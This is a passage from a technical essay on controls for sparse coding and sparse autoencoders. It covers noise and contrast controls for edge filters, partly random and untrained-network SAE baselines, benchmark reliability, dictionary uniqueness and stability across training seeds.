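Olshausen and Field got the same components from noise as from their photographs, so the apparent edges fail the control. The first few components look oriented only because they combine a small number of low-frequency waves.

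Sparse methods should behave differently, because a phase-randomised photograph is a sum of many waves with independent phases, which makes its pixel values nearly Gaussian. Whitened photographs have clearly positive excess kurtosis, and randomising their phases brings it close to zero, the value for a Gaussian distribution. Once such noise is fully whitened, ICA has no structure left to find. It would still return filters, but they should change from run to run. Ricci and colleagues saw a similar failure in artificial data with one hidden non-Gaussian direction. With too few samples, FastICA returned a direction that overlapped with the hidden one no more than a random direction would, by about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.06 for d = 256.

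The control of Ingrosso and Goldt described earlier, in which localised filters disappeared on Gaussian images, supports this prediction, although their network learned from labels. They measured how localised a filter is by

Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)²

which is 1 for a filter with a single nonzero weight and about 0.002 for a plain wave across 28 by 28 pixels. On the Gaussian images it stayed near zero throughout training. In a smaller version of the experiment, networks trained on the two kinds of image had the same error at first. The errors separated at about the time when the filters for the sharp-edged images began to localise, which suggests that the network learned from pairwise correlations first.

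But ICA also learns oriented filters from a simple simulation of the spontaneous waves of activity in a developing retina. These waves contain no objects, so passing this control does not show that a filter is specific to photographs.

### Peaked responses without edges

In 1996, Roland Baddeley proposed that sparse responses may simply reflect differences in contrast across a photograph. A filter whose weights add up to zero gives small responses in low-contrast regions, such as sky, and large ones in high-contrast regions, such as foliage. The distribution of its responses therefore has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, even if the filter doesn't match any particular feature.

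If the responses are Gaussian wherever the contrast is constant, and v is their variance there, then

excess kurtosis = 3 × (variance of v) / (mean of v)²

Suppose a filter's response is Gaussian with variance v, where v is 0.1 in three quarters of the image and 3.7 in the rest. Then v has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 2.4, and the response over the whole image has an excess kurtosis of about 7.3. This calculation doesn't assume any edges. Eichhorn and colleagues also found peaked responses with random filters, which is good evidence that this happens in real photographs.

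Baddeley also compared filters by how peaked their responses were. Of those he tested, the difference between two neighbouring pixels had the most peaked responses, but also the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. To make responses as peaked as possible, centre-surround filters should be as small as possible and oriented filters should all be vertical. Real cells do not fit this pattern, so he concluded that a peaked response alone means little.

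That conclusion seems right for a single filter, but it is a weaker objection to a whole dictionary. Sparse coding and ICA need different filters that together represent the patch, so the 256 filters cannot all be the same two-pixel difference. The useful comparison is with random patterns on the same images, as in Olshausen and Field's kurtosis measurements.

Randomising the phases of a whole photograph removes its edges and evens out its contrast, so it cannot show which change mattered. A better control for Baddeley's point would multiply whitened noise by a map of a photograph's local contrast. Filters would give peaked responses to this noise even though it has no contours. If Baddeley is right, the noise should favour very small filters, because a large filter averages over regions of different contrast. If ICA learned small filters from this noise and oriented ones only from the photographs,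 contrast could explain the size of the edge filters but not their orientation.

### Removing part of the learning

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested what happens when parts of an SAE stay random. They trained SAEs on the activations of language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. One layer of this model has 2,304 activations, and each SAE had 73,728 features. They compared ordinary training with three baselines:

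- Frozen Decoder keeps the basis functions at random values, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- Frozen Encoder keeps the encoding filters at random values, while the cut-offs and the basis functions learn.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each basis function move, but only as long as its cosine with its random starting direction is at least 0.8.

The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs; 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72; and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72. To measure interpretability, one language model described a feature from passages that activate it, and another used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would also activate it. Half of them did, so guessing scores 0.5. Probing tested how well the single best feature could identify a property of a text, such as its sentiment. An edit might replace the feature values for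 "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and it succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French.

The headline scores come from different baselines. The table shows results for one SAE design, including two stricter versions of the Soft-Frozen Decoder, with the cosine limits converted to angles:

| What stays random | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
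| Nothing | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Basis functions, within 37° of the start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Basis functions, within 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Basis functions, within 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Basis functions, completely | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoding filters, completely | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

One baseline matched trained SAEs on editing but was clearly worse on probing. The baseline that came closest to them on probing was much worse on editing.

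"Nearly frozen" basis functions can still change considerably. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, which is the overlap between the vertical and tilted edges used as an example throughout. At this limit, a basis function can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a direction set freely by training. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a substantial match. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any basis function. This rules out close recovery but not useful partial alignment. In the table, the editing score drops from 0.681 to 0.554 when the permitted movement is reduced from 18 degrees to none, which suggests that the movement matters.

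The editing scores average two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing would get 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. In a later layer of Gemma, trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, so their similar scores may only mean that neither edited much.

Another objection is that each baseline freezes only half of the SAE. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn to activate a feature on a consistent set of passages, and the interpretability test depends only on when a feature is active. Freezing the encoder is therefore the more relevant control. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so learning clearly makes features more readable.

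Korznikov and colleagues ran three training seeds for each variant. In one-sided tests, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so "match" overstates the overall result. But random basis functions still closed most of the gap between guessing (0.5) and a trained SAE's probing score. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the individual patterns are right, as it was for the random patches that classified images well. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

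They also compared image features from trained SAEs with features from completely random SAEs in CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions. Some trained features in two of the four layers showed clearer themes, but many in the other two were ambiguous. They compared rare features by eye and did not measure the difference.

### Features of an untrained network

Another control is to train the SAE on a network whose weights are still random. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues did this with transformers, the usual architecture of language models. They reported that the features scored about as high on automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained transformers.

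A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find interpretable features in an untrained transformer because the text is not random. Even without training, the transformer gives each word its own pattern of activations. If "river" appears in one passage in a thousand, its pattern is rare but recurring, which is the kind of pattern an SAE is trained to extract. A language model can then correctly label the feature as "the word river", but the label describes only the input, since the network has learned nothing about rivers.

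An SAE might well find edges in an untrained image network too, because photographs contain edges and random filters pass on some of that structure. Researchers can therefore attribute a feature to training only if they show that it is absent from, or much weaker in, the same architecture with random weights. A trained network may still use a feature that a random network also has.

### How reliable are the scores?

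If trained and partly random SAEs get similar scores, the SAEs may be similar, or the tests may be unable to tell them apart. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed, and calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be to count as reliably different. The threshold was 0.016 for interpretability, 0.035 for probing with one feature, and 0.004 for editing.

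The headline interpretability scores and the probing scores both show a gap of 0.03, but only the interpretability gap exceeds its threshold. The editing gap of 0.01 is larger than the noise from repeating the test but smaller than the standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05 that Korznikov and colleagues found between training runs, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. These thresholds come from another SAE and may not transfer exactly.

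Two other tests were worse, because they could rank a barely trained SAE above a finished one. One removes the features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier for professions, and measures how much the bias falls. The other removes the features linked to one category and checks that classifiers for other categories still work. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell as training went on.

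Chanin also trained four similar SAE variants with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several common tests, a different variant scored best with each seed. The most reliable probing test used 113 datasets instead of five. A small improvement published from one training run may therefore be due to the seed.

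### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Repeated training can return the same filters only if the data determine them. The data never determine the order of the basis functions, and often don't determine their lengths, because a smaller coefficient can offset a longer basis function. Researchers therefore ignore differences in order and length.

Suppose every patch is an exact sum of at most k basis functions. If a patch had two different codes, their difference would give a combination of at most 2k basis functions that adds up to zero. The code is therefore unique if no 2k basis functions can cancel in this way. The earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) meets this condition for k = 1 because no two of its basis functions are parallel. It fails for k = 2 because three basis functions in two dimensions can always cancel.

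The dictionary also has to be unique. If each patch uses one basis function, all patches lie on a few lines through zero, and each line gives the direction of one basis function. If each patch uses two, the patches lie on planes, and the basis functions lie along the lines where the planes meet. Mathematicians have proved versions of this for larger numbers of active basis functions, given enough varied, noise-free patches.

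Three things can spoil uniqueness in practice:

- If the data are Gaussian, every rotation of a whitened dictionary fits equally well.
- If two patterns always occur together in the same proportions, nothing in the data separates them.
- If the patterns form a continuous family, such as edges at every position and angle, a finite dictionary has to pick samples from it, and many selections are about equally good.

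### A unique answer that training can miss

Even a unique dictionary can be hard to find. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. Any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are independent, so no activation has two different exact codes this sparse. When all features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, which shares out the active features over a whole batch of inputs, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance.

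They then made some features far more common than others, as in real networks. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three each recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common.

The chosen frequencies help explain how the variance could be so high. They ranged from about 6% of examples down to about 3 in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%, so a dictionary can miss thousands of rare features with little increase in reconstruction error.

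This experiment shows convincingly that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without learning the right features. It is weaker evidence about how many features SAEs miss in a real network, because the artificial features activate independently. TopK's advantage also didn't appear in the tests on Gemma, where its partly random versions again performed almost as well as the trained one.

### The same data with a different seed

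In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, Meta's language model, changing only the random starting values. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, only about 30% of the features were shared between training runs. They concluded that a set of SAE features is a useful way to break activations into parts, but not a complete and universal list of what the model uses.

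An overlap of 30% is still far above chance. Llama's main activation vector has 4,096 dimensions. Among 131,000 random directions in that space, the closest one to a given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with it. The data evidently determine some features well.

Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK was less stable than an ordinary SAE with the summed penalty, whereas Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered artificial features best. Both findings can be true, because the artificial activations had one right answer, while real activations may have many nearly equal ones and a hard limit on active features forces training to settle on one of them.

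*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that that choice can be delicate even without retraining. The study reworded texts while keeping their meaning, then checked whether active TopK features stayed active. Increasing the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered the average rate at which rare features stayed active from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. Features just above the cut-off were the most likely to drop out, because a small change could put another feature ahead of them. Huang and colleagues note that some rare features may track wording, and those should change when the wording does. But small differences between training runs could plausibly reorder features with similar activations in the same way, which would help explain TopK's dependence on the seed.

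### The family returns, the individual may not

For image filters, a low overlap between seeds can hide a very stable result. Take an edge filter whose stripes repeat every 8 pixels, under an envelope about 10 pixels wide. Its overlap with a shifted copy is approximately:

| Shift across the stripes | 0 pixels | 1 pixel | 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

If a second run learned the same vertical edge 2 pixels to the side, and no other filter close to the original, the filter would appear to have vanished in a one-to-one comparison, even though anyone looking at the two grids would see vertical edges in both.

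Oriented edge filters are persistent as a family. Researchers got them with different penalties, with ICA, with spiking networks and in classifiers trained with labels. Olshausen and Field also trained a smaller dictionary of 144 basis functions on 12 by 12 patches and again got small, oriented filters at several scales. Filters within a family can still vary. Ingrosso and Goldt's localised filters differed mainly in position, since they tiled the input and a network that shared filters across positions learned filters of much the same shape.

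Showing that a family of filters recurs across training runs takes a different test from showing that an individual filter does. To test a family, one can fit a Gabor function to every filter and compare the distributions of angle, frequency and width between runs. To test an individual filter, one has to match the dictionaries one to one, and preferably also check that matched units respond to the same patches. The first test is enough to support a general claim, such as that training on photographs tends to produce oriented edge filters, but using unit 57 to explain a particular decision requires the second.

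Shared families may also explain some of the 70% of features that Paulo and Belrose could not match between runs, but that figure alone does not show how many. One could test this by trying to rebuild each unmatched feature from a few features of the other run. This should be easier for a feature from a continuous family, which can be rebuilt from its neighbours, than for one that reflects an accident of training.

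### Dictionaries of different sizes

Changing the size of the dictionary is a harder test, because a larger dictionary has room for new features. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they captured information missing from the smaller SAE. Others could replace features that the smaller SAE already had.

Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the basis functions of the first and found that these were often made of simpler parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. The researchers concluded that SAEs do not find a single correct set of units. No SAE size they examined gave a set that was both complete and made up of indivisible units.

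A feature can therefore appear in every training run at one dictionary size and still result from that choice of size. The curve features of InceptionV1 are probably an example, since their number depends on the dictionary. A concept like Einstein is different, because one feature for a recurring combination and three features for its parts can both be correct descriptions. The sparsity penalty and the dictionary size determine which description an SAE learns.

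### Making the dictionary more stable

Researchers can also restrict the dictionary so that different training runs produce more similar results. In 2025, Thomas Fel and collaborators proposed archetypal SAEs for large vision models. Each basis function must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, which rules out directions far from the data. They reported much more stable dictionaries, and a slightly relaxed version reconstructed the activations about as well as the best existing SAEs.

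But restricting a method can make its runs agree without bringing the dictionary closer to the truth. If every run of the Frozen Decoder started from the same random basis functions, all the dictionaries would be identical, even though none had been learned from the data. PCA likewise returns the same components every time when their variances differ clearly, including the blurred "edge" that noise also produces. A stable filter still has to pass the control with randomised images, and a stable SAE feature still has to pass the comparison with an untrained network.
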